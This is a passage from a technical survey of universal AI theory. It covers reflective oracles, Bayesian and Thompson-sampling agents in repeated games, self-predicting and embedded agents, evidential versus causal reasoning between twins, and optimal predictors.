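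Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Leike and colleagues point out that adding it to the class destroys the grain of truth. Suppose a player has just defected against an opponent who was still cooperating. A grim-trigger opponent will never cooperate again, but Tit for Tat will if the player does. The player can find out which opponent it faces by cooperating for two rounds. Compared with defecting forever, this test lowers the player's payoff by 1.9 against a grim trigger and raises it by 8 against Tit for Tat, so it is worthwhile if the probability of Tit for Tat is above about 19 per cent. But no strategy in the enlarged class defects first and later returns to cooperation. If one is added, the best response may again lie outside the class.

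### What the impossibility theorems exclude

For years, researchers found only small classes like this one, and several theorems suggested that no large class could exist. John Nachbar's results from 1997 and 2005 apply to repeated games such as Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and it is a disadvantage to reveal a definite move in advance. In these games, no class of strategies has all four of the following properties:

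- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains the same under simple modifications, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only makes moves that the randomising strategy makes with probability above $\varepsilon$.
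- **Consistency:** each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see with deterministic strategies. Suppose the matcher in Matching Pennies has an optimal strategy that never randomises. By symmetry, the class also contains a strategy for the other player that works out the matcher's next move and plays the opposite, so the matcher loses every round. But by learnability the matcher comes to predict its opponent, and a best response would then win every round, so its strategy was not optimal. The opponent works like the program $D$, which defeated every predictor by doing the opposite of the prediction. Purity extends the argument to strategies that randomise.

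Strategies that use a reflective oracle have the other three properties but not purity. Wyeth and colleagues show that purity fails by constructing a strategy through diagonalisation. Given a list $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ of all the machines, the strategy asks the oracle in round $t$ whether $T_t$ would play 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If $T_t$ is deterministic, the strategy never makes the same move as $T_t$ in that round. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so none of them can be the counterpart that purity requires. The diagonal strategy is also on the list, say as $T_k$. In round $k$ it does the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, like the liar $L$, so it plays each action with probability one half.

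Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) reach a negative result in another way. They change the players' payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. A rational player in Matching Pennies randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. After the change this has probability zero, so the players almost surely don't randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them predicts correctly but doesn't choose the action that would win.

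Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs take the game outside it. They also argue that exact ties are less of a coincidence than they seem. The players' beliefs average over all machines, including some that may run forever, and the oracle decides how to complete those. It can therefore influence the players' expected values enough to make them exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it means the players randomise because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs to make them indifferent, which is a delicate basis for a theory of learning.

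### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

The oracle can also be used to build a universal learner. Ordinary Solomonoff induction gives weight to every program but can't predict a world that contains another Solomonoff inductor. In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein and colleagues replace these programs with probabilistic oracle machines and run the predictor itself on one.

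Each hypothesis is a machine that takes all the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. Earlier versions used oracles that answered questions about whole strings. The post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains that this was unnecessary because an oracle for single bits gives the probability of each next bit, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any string.

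To predict the next bit after a string $x$, reflective Solomonoff induction uses rejection sampling:

1. Draw a machine at random from the prior, in the version that always halts.
2. Use the oracle to compute the probability that this machine would have produced $x$.
3. With that probability, keep the machine and output its next bit. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

This procedure gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, "always heads" and "fair coin" start out equally likely. After three heads, the procedure always keeps "always heads" if it draws that hypothesis, but keeps "fair coin" only one time in eight. It therefore ends up using "always heads" with probability 8/9, which was the Bayesian weight.

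The predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute, including those that call the predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of an environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor learns to give each bit probability one half, as we would expect from the liar $L$.

Reflective AIXI adds actions. Each hypothesis is now a machine that takes the history of actions and observations and outputs the next observation one bit at a time. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one, it plays approximately a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They see its unlimited computing power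 as a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

A comment on the single-bit post points out a gap in the sampling procedure. The procedure needs prior weights that the machine can compute to any chosen precision, but a program can only approximate the usual Solomonoff weights from below, because a shorter description of a hypothesis may still turn up.

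### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used these ideas to solve the grain of truth problem in 2016. They fix a reflective oracle $O$ and let every machine with access to $O$ define an environment. If a machine sometimes runs forever, the oracle completes its output probabilities. The resulting class, $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$, contains every computable environment. As in Eisenstat's result, listing the machines also lists the whole class.

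The Bayesian mixture over this class belongs to the class. A machine with the oracle can estimate the probability that each hypothesis gives to an observation, and it can approximate the weighted sum from below. That is enough to sample from the sum, apart from some missing probability, which the oracle fills in. The completed mixture $\bar\xi$ satisfies

$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) \;\geq\; w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

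for every environment $\nu$ in the class and all sequences of percepts $e$ and actions $a$. This property is called *dominance*. If an environment has prior weight 1/1,000, the mixture never gives what happens less than a thousandth of the probability that this environment gives it. If that environment is the true one, the agent's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the correct value.

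The class also contains an optimal policy for each environment. An agent can estimate an action's long-run value by looking far enough ahead, because later rewards count for less and the total is finite. It then uses the oracle query from the previous section to compare actions and break exact ties. Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that machines with the oracle typically can't compute it.

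The mixture is one of the environments in the class, so the Bayesian agent, a policy that is optimal for the mixture, is also computable with the oracle. A world that contains several Bayesian agents is therefore also in the class, provided the rest of the world is computable with the oracle. Each agent gives that world positive prior probability, even though the other agents are as powerful as it is.

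### A program that uses its own completion

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it neither formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. The paper concentrated on unknown games and on agents that are not strictly Bayesian. It suggested that players with a reflective oracle could meet the conditions of the 1993 theorem, but did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. It also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is not required.

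The missing element was a strategy $\zeta$ that represents complete uncertainty about what an opponent will do. It should dominate every strategy $\pi$ that is computable with the oracle, and be computable with the oracle itself. The natural candidate is the weighted sum $\sum_\pi w_\pi \pi$, but Solomonoff-type weights add up to less than 1, so some probability is missing. The oracle can fill in the missing probability for a machine that samples the next action, but it is not clear that such a machine exists for this sum. The probability of the next action is the probability of the whole history including that action, divided by the probability of the history so far. A program can approximate both only from below. Since a larger denominator makes the ratio smaller, the program can't determine whether its current estimate of the ratio is too high or too low.

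The solution is a program $Q$ that has its own source code and uses *its own completion* as the denominator. The oracle makes this number available to any precision, by bisection. Write $\pi_Q$ for the completed version of $Q$, $h$ for the history, and $\pi(a_{<t})$ for the probability that $\pi$ gives to the actions before round $t$, given the observations. Then $Q$ outputs the action $a_t$ with probability

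$$\lambda_Q(a_t \mid h) = \sum_\pi w_\pi\, \frac{\pi(a_{<t})}{\pi_Q(a_{<t})}\, \pi(a_t \mid h)$$

The weights $w_\pi$ are now the only approximations from below in this formula, so $Q$ can sample from it. There is no infinite regress, because $Q$ queries the oracle about $Q$ and never runs a copy of itself.

The strategy $\zeta$ is defined as $\pi_Q$. Completion can only raise the probability of an action, so

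$$\zeta(a_{\leq t}) \;\geq\; \zeta(a_{<t})\,\lambda_Q(a_t \mid h) \;=\; \sum_\pi w_\pi\, \pi(a_{\leq t})$$

The denominator cancels, and the right-hand side is the weighted sum that the program was meant to imitate.

Suppose the only strategies are "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "fair coin" with weight 1/4. In the first round, $Q$ outputs heads with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 1/8, and runs forever with probability 1/4. Suppose also that the oracle splits the remaining 1/4 evenly, so that $\zeta$ plays heads with probability 3/4. After one head, the weighted sum for two heads is $1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16$. Dividing this by the 3/4 probability of the first head gives the probability that $Q$ outputs heads again, which is also 3/4. The probability of two heads under $\zeta$ is therefore at least $3/4 \times 3/4 = 9/16$, as dominance requires.

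The same construction gives a predictor for bit sequences. Kusum uses it to study worlds that the agent can only partly model. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits in some uncomputable way. The true source isn't among the predictor's hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this simple pattern unless one first rescales its probabilities to sum to 1.

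Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. Because of the oracle, the predictor's class includes this hypothesis, so dominance applies to it. The two agree on odd bits, so any difference in their performance comes from the even ones. If the hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times in the infinite sequence, whatever the adversary does. This is a useful addition to results that assume an agent has a complete model of its world, which an embedded agent will rarely have.

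### Convergence in known games

Wyeth and colleagues use $\zeta$ to apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Each player in a computable repeated game treats each opponent's strategy as $\zeta$ and uses the oracle to compute a best response. That response is itself a strategy in the class, so $\zeta$ gives it positive weight, and all the players' beliefs meet the theorem's condition. The players therefore converge to playing an approximate Nash equilibrium.

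In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. They randomise, even though some deterministic strategy is always optimal for a Bayesian player, because the optimal deterministic strategies may lie outside the class. The strategies inside the class let the oracle break ties, which it can do at random.

When all the players are learners of this kind, they end up at equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't imply that a rational player should randomise from the start. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a player of rock, paper, scissors who has seen an opponent choose rock most of the time. A Bayesian will naturally choose paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to randomise.

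The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption matters less when an opponent's strategy is computable without an oracle. The learner's hypothesis class includes every such strategy, whichever reflective oracle the learner uses, so the learner can still predict it.

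### Why Bayesian agents can fail in unknown games

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules and their own payoffs. When agents must also learn these, a grain of truth is no longer enough. In some environments, one wrong action causes a permanent loss. A Bayesian agent that thinks it may be in such an environment avoids the action, and so never finds out whether the danger was real.

For Solomonoff induction, choosing a different universal machine to define the prior changes the error bounds only by a constant. For AIXI, however, Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make the agent misbehave drastically. For example, a *dogmatic prior* gives very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The agent will then depart from the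 policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

Leike and colleagues apply this to repeated Matching Pennies, where the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0. The agents don't know that they are playing this game, or even that there is another player. The matcher has a dogmatic prior in favour of repeating the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, and the other agent has one in favour of always showing heads. The coins match in two rounds out of three, so the matcher's average reward is 2/3 and the other agent's is 1/3.

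Either agent could win every round by changing its strategy. The matcher could always show heads, and the other agent could play tails, tails, heads. But if each is 99 per cent sure that departing from its policy leads to hell, departing is worth at most 0.01, even if it would otherwise win every round. That is far less than 1/3. Experience doesn't weaken the belief, because as long as the agent follows the policy, the hell hypothesis predicts the same rewards as the harmless one. The agents therefore never approach an equilibrium, although each agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

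This example shows that any general convergence theorem for Bayesian agents in unknown games would need further assumptions about their priors. The priors here are deliberately perverse, so agents with more natural priors may not behave this way.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes the agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, rather than acting on the average of them all. It acts as if that hypothesis were true for an *effective horizon*, then draws again. The effective horizon is a period long enough to include all but a small fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total weight of future rewards. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the last, $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$ gives a horizon of 22 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent keeps to each hypothesis for longer.

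An agent that is 99 per cent sure of hell draws some other hypothesis about once in a hundred tries. If that hypothesis recommends leaving the usual policy, the agent does so, and the first positive reward it then gets eliminates the hell hypothesis. Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

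Here $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the value of continuing with the agent's policy $\pi$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the value of the best possible continuation.

This single-agent result also implies convergence for multiple agents. If the game and the other agents' policies are computable with the oracle, the environment each agent faces is in $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$, so each agent learns to act almost optimally in it. Leike and colleagues conclude that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given agent is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response converges to 1. When all the agents do so, they are in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. With a suitable oracle, their strategies are also limit-computable.

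In Matching Pennies, this means both agents' expected rewards approach 1/2. Each could get 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so a near-best response earns almost that much or more, and the two rewards always sum to 1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

The argument requires Thompson sampling itself to be computable with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for priors whose weights sum to 1 and which the agent can estimate to any precision. The usual Solomonoff weights don't qualify because they sum to less than 1, so an agent drawing a hypothesis might never get one. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the results would still sum to 1. Leike and colleagues' remark that the missing weight is unimportant holds for the mixture, which the oracle can complete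 as a whole, but Thompson sampling requires the individual weights.

Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests, because it compares the agent's policy only with the best continuation from the agent's current position. If hell is real, a Thompson sampler may well enter it while experimenting, whereas a cautious Bayesian agent would stay out. Every action in hell yields 0, so the Thompson sampler counts as optimal from then on.

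The agents also learn best responses only for the histories that occur. Suppose a shop threatens a price war against any new competitor, and the threat keeps competitors away. A price war might hurt the shop more than sharing the market would, but if the shop never fights one, it may never learn this. Staying away is a best response to the shop's strategy, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even if carrying out the threat would be a mistake.

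Agents who know the game and one another's strategies from the start avoid such mistakes, because they play the subgame perfect equilibrium described in the previous section. Leike and colleagues argue that learners can't be expected to do the same, because they can't learn about parts of the environment they never interact with.

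## Agents that also predict their own actions

The learners described so far predict their percepts and calculate their actions. They have beliefs about an environment that may contain agents like themselves, but no beliefs about which policy they are following. An agent that also predicts its own actions can keep separate beliefs about its environment and about itself, or it can hold a single joint belief about the whole history of actions and percepts. With a joint belief, its own choice may be evidence about the rest of the world.

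### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues kept the beliefs separate in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be following, which it updates on its own past actions. After a history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI searches through all its possible future choices, but Self-AIXI optimises only the current one. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing what strategy we will end up following.

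The agent can still come to act as if it planned far ahead. At first $\zeta$ predicts aimless behaviour, and the agent improves on it by planning one step ahead. As these improved actions accumulate in the agent's history, $\zeta$ learns to predict them. Planning one step ahead using these new predictions then amounts to planning two steps ahead.

This only works if $\zeta$ can learn to predict the agent, so the agent's policy must be in the class that $\zeta$ covers. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing such a class. Constructing one is the grain of truth problem for an agent that has to predict itself, and Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a reflective oracle. They take $\zeta$ to be the strategy built from the program that uses its own completion. A machine with the oracle can then compute Self-AIXI's policy, as with the Bayesian agents of the previous section, so that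 policy is in the class. The environment can use the same oracle. Sharing an oracle is easier to defend here than in a game, because a single agent uses it for beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

The result shows that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about itself, but not that it learns to act well. For example, the agent might choose in every episode between a sure reward of 0.4 and entering a passage, where two correct moves in a row earn 1 and any mistake earns 0. If its self-model gives each correct move a probability of 1/2, the agent values entering at 1/4 and takes the 0.4. Inside the passage it would make both moves correctly, since each is the better option, but it never enters and so never observes this. An agent that planned two steps itself, entering and making the first move, and left only the last move to the self-model would value the passage at 1/2 and enter.

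Catt and colleagues ruled out such cases by assuming, roughly, that the self-model does not fall much further short of the optimum after an untried action than after the actions it expects the agent to take. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, and they avoid relying on it by increasing the number of planned steps over time.

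*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests a different fix. With a small probability $\tau$ the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted value. This agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the disputed assumption. In the example, one exploratory visit could be enough. If the self-model adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, two correct moves raise each probability to 2/3 and the value of entering to 4/9, above 0.4.

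### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so nothing it learns about one changes its beliefs about the other. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to remove this separation, which is to treat the interaction as a single sequence, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, and apply Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$ to all of it. The resulting agent, *Joint AIXI*, predicts each percept by conditioning on everything before it, including the action just taken, and plans optimally using these predictions.

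Conditioning on an action changes the weights of the hypotheses. After history $h$ and action $a$, hypothesis $\nu_i$ has weight

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

If one hypothesis gave the action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, conditioning on the action multiplies the odds of the first against the second by nine before any percept arrives. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory.

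Like AIXI's, joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the true history may lie outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about such actions, so they analyse the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI can then fail to predict even a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, it infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability that falls short of 1 by a fixed margin, and the probability it gives to the whole correct sequence of percepts tends to zero.

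AIXI's own mixture does not have this problem, because it dominates the copying environment and so always assigns the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability. Joint AIXI's predictor therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and AIXI's learning guarantees do not carry over to joint AIXI.

Neither theorem shows that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice. The damaging sequence of actions is uncomputable, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, might never produce it. Rescaling the universal mixture's predictions to sum to 1 at each step is a partial remedy, because the predictor then learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

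They also describe a variant that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well each predicted the percepts, given the actions. Its mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. In their view, the variant seems to combine causal and evidential reasoning while scoring hypotheses by the causal standard.

The comparison explains why they rate reflective AIXI so highly. Its actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so there is no reason to treat those actions as if an adversary had chosen them. A machine with the oracle can also compute the conditional probabilities of actions and percepts directly, so converting between a joint distribution and an environment is trivial. Reflective AIXI also has the advantage over AIXI of being limit-computable, as discussed earlier.

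### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also use a joint belief, but they require the agent's own behaviour to be among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis, which they call a *universe* $\lambda$, assigns a probability to every history of actions and percepts as seen by one agent, so it describes that agent's policy and way of learning, its surroundings, and any other agents in them. The mixture of universes, $\rho$, consists of a self-model $\rho(a \mid h)$, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, which predicts the percept that follows. An *embedded best response* is a policy optimal for the environment model.

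A joint belief makes a difference only if the prior connects the agent's policy with its environment. Take a universe $\lambda$ that consists of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$. If the prior always satisfies $w(\lambda) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs. The *degree of functional similarity* measures the departure from this:

$$S(\lambda, w) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

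For example, suppose an agent and its opponent have the same 1,000 equally likely policies. If the agent treats the two policies as independent, each pair has a weight of one in a million. If it instead assigns 10 per cent probability to the opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the two as independent, each pair of identical policies has a weight of about one in 10,000. This is roughly a hundred times as much, so $S$ is about 6.7 bits.

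A connected prior can speed up learning. The predictor's total expected error, measured in bits, is at most $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$ in universe $\lambda$. This bound falls from 19.9 bits to 13.3 for a pair of copies, but rises slightly for pairs that differ. These are only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues give examples in which a strongly connected prior leads to exactly the same predictions as an independent one. They also prove that the connected prior does at least as well on average when universes are weighted by that same prior.

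A prior that favours simple programs automatically connects agents, because a universe with two copies of an agent needs that agent's program only once. Its description is therefore roughly half as long as that of a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The amount depends on the universal machine used to measure description length.

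### The reflective universal inductor

The grain of truth problem now includes the agent itself, because the list of universes must contain universes whose inhabitants, including the agent, choose actions by consulting the mixture over that same list. Meulemans and colleagues show that machines with a reflective oracle provide such a list, and they also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*.

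A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine that uses it, whereas the inductor is a single universal predictor, and the programs among its hypotheses can query its forecasts. These forecasts must be a fixed point, like an oracle's answers, because the programs' behavior depends on them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent inductor exists.

The universal agents in this framework can only approximate the values of their actions, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle can compare two actions exactly with one query. The convergence theorem allows for this approximation. It covers agents that plan finitely many steps ahead with some error, provided the horizon grows and the error shrinks over time.

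### Twins who don't know that they are twins

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows from the start that its opponent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a repeated version in which the agents have to discover that they are similar. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The players care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation.

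Both agents start with a probability $\alpha$ that the opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise expect an opponent drawn independently from a prior over deterministic policies. Let $q$ be the current probability of a copy, and $c$ the probability that an independent opponent cooperates in this round. A copy makes the same move as the agent, so

- cooperating is worth $2\,[q + (1-q)c]$, and
- defecting is worth $1 + 2(1-q)c$.

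The difference is $2q - 1$, so an evidential agent cooperates exactly when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agents begin by defecting. But both of them defect, and every matching move is evidence for the copy hypothesis. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does. Under the copy hypothesis, one policy has to do this, which has probability $m_k$. Under the other hypothesis, two independent policies have to do it, which has probability $m_k^2$. By Bayes' rule,

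$$q_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If 5 per cent of the prior is on policies that defect forever in this situation, and the rest halves with every round, then $q$ rises from 10 per cent to 17, 28, 40 and then 50.4 per cent. The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth. Their moves continue to match, so $q$ keeps rising and they never defect again.

The outcome is sensitive to the prior. If the prior assigns 15 per cent to permanent defectors instead of 5, $q$ never rises above 43 per cent and the twins defect forever. An agent that mistakes a stranger for a copy loses little. If the stranger also defects in the fifth round, the agent gets 0 instead of 1, but the differing moves rule out the copy hypothesis and the agent defects from then on.

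### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium can't describe the cooperating twins, because its definition varies one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture of universes, and each mixture predicts the actual play correctly. In repeated games with known payoffs, embedded agents converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every history positive probability.

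If both twins are certain to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates *given* that the other defects is undefined. The solution is to use beliefs that give defection a small probability $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero.

The answer depends on which sequence one uses. If the twins always slip together, both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that defects then expects its twin to defect too, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the twins slip independently, an agent that defects still expects its twin to cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Defecting is then worth nearly 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the limit, mutual cooperation has probability 1 under both beliefs, so observing the agents cooperate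 cannot show which belief is right.

An *embedded equilibrium* removes some of this freedom by making the agents share a probability distribution $q$ over a set of permitted universes. This distribution expresses how the agents resemble one another, for example because they are copies or relatives. Each agent uses $q$ to predict what the others would do if it took an action that it is certain not to take. With a $q$ that makes the players near-perfect twins, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, but mutual defection is not, since either player would expect a payoff of almost 2 from cooperating. With a $q$ that makes them independent, the Nash equilibria reappear. Embedded agents in a repeated game converge to an approximate embedded equilibrium if they all use the same mixture.

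This differs from correlated equilibrium, where a player who ignores the mediator's message doesn't expect the other players to change what they do.

### Is one's own choice evidence?

A causal decision theorist will object that by the fifth round, the twin's program and the history are both settled, so the twin's next move is too. Whatever that move is, defecting yields 1 more. The model seems to support this objection. In every universe that the agent considers in the repeated game, the players move independently given the history. Their moves are linked only in the mixture, because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. On this view, the agent cooperates because of its ignorance, not because of anything its action does.

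Evidential reasoners reply that the agent's own move is just as settled as the twin's. If the two are deterministic copies with the same history, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so the outcome that gives the extra unit can't occur. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Choosing an action rules out every deterministic universe in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the best universes.

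The causal theorist can accept all of this as a description of what the agent should *expect* and still deny that it is a reason to act. The mathematics is compatible with both the causal and evidential views, since one can define a causal version of the same agent that updates its beliefs about universes on percepts but not on its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the evidential version: it allows new ways to cooperate, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. Neither is a reply to the causal theorist's objection, so their theorems are best read as describing what evidential agents would do.

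The dispute also matters less when the agent has to learn how its environment works. An agent with separate beliefs about its environment can include the hypothesis that the environment copies its action. If it gives this hypothesis the probability $\alpha$, it starts to cooperate at the same point as the evidential twin, but because it believes that its cooperation *causes* the opponent to cooperate. This belief is false, but nothing the twins observe contradicts it. The remaining difference is in the prior. A universe with two identical agents gets a higher prior because it is simple, whereas Meulemans and colleagues think it is harder to justify a high probability for an environment that happens to copy the agent's moves.

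### The five-and-ten problem

An agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take can also be faulty when it is the only player. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain it will take the five, the expected value of taking the ten is again undefined.

An agent that uses formal proofs instead of probabilities can make the wrong choice because of a valid proof. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and takes the five if it finds one. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the five. The part about the ten is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So the statement is true if it is provable. Since this can itself be proved, the statement is provable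 by Löb's theorem. If the agent finds this proof first, it takes the five.

For probabilistic agents, Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. This makes the conditional expectation well defined, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose the agent is 99.8 per cent sure that it will take the five dollars. It assigns 0.15 per cent to universes in which it takes the ten and gets nothing, perhaps because it only does so when something has broken, and 0.05 per cent to universes in which it takes the ten and gets 10 dollars. Given that it takes the ten, the agent expects $0.05/0.2 \times 10 = 2.50$ dollars, so it takes the five, as it predicted.

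If the choice repeats, a patient agent would still try the ten, since a one-in-four chance of an extra 5 dollars in every later round is worth the risk of losing 5 dollars once. But it will not try the ten if doing so in the bad universes means getting nothing ever again. This is the dogmatic prior of the previous section, applied to the agent's beliefs about itself.

Always taking the five is even a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn their rewards, *any* combination of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Correct predictions about what actually happens during play therefore guarantee almost nothing about how good the agent's choices are.

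Random exploration solves the problem for a single agent. With $\tau = 0.01$ and two actions, an agent that prefers the five takes the ten about once in 200 rounds. The first 10-dollar payoff refutes the hypothesis that taking the ten pays nothing. The agent then takes the ten except when exploration makes it take the five, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per round.

The same remedy can destroy cooperation between twins. If both intend to cooperate but each explores using its own random coin, an agent defects only because of its own coin, which is independent of its twin's. With $\tau = 0.02$, a defecting agent's twin still cooperates 99 per cent of the time, so defecting earns 2.98 on average and cooperating earns 1.98. An agent that learns these true conditional probabilities will start to defect, even if it reasons evidentially. Twins could avoid this by using a common source of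 randomness to explore in the same rounds, but agents that don't yet know they are twins have no obvious way to arrange it. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting exploration methods to connected beliefs for future work.

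## Optimal predictors: the best estimate within a computing budget

The agents described so far may lack information, but they always have enough time to compute. Optimal predictors are for a reasoner that has all the relevant facts but too little computing power to work out what they imply.

Suppose someone picks a random whole number near $10^{100}$ and asks you whether it is prime, and you can only test whether 2 or 3 divides it. By the prime number theorem, about one in every $\ln N$ numbers near $N$ is prime. The natural logarithm of $10^{100}$ is about 230, so the probability before any test is about 0.43 per cent. If 2 or 3 divides the number, it is not prime. A third of all numbers are divisible by neither, including every prime of this size, so if neither divides this one, the probability triples to 1.3 per cent.

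The digits of the number determine whether it is prime. The 1.3 per cent is the share of primes among numbers that these two tests cannot distinguish from it. *Optimal Predictors*, an early draft of the theory, has a similar example. A friend offers you ten to one that the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is composite. The number is odd, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it, which raises the probability that it is prime from about 6 per cent to over 20. The bet is worth taking if that probability is above one in eleven, so you should accept, although you will lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

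These examples illustrate a limited budget, but their estimates do not come from an optimal predictor. An optimal predictor has to do as well as every polynomial-time program, meaning every program whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Some of these programs decide exactly whether a number is prime, so an optimal predictor would have to be almost certain of the right answer.

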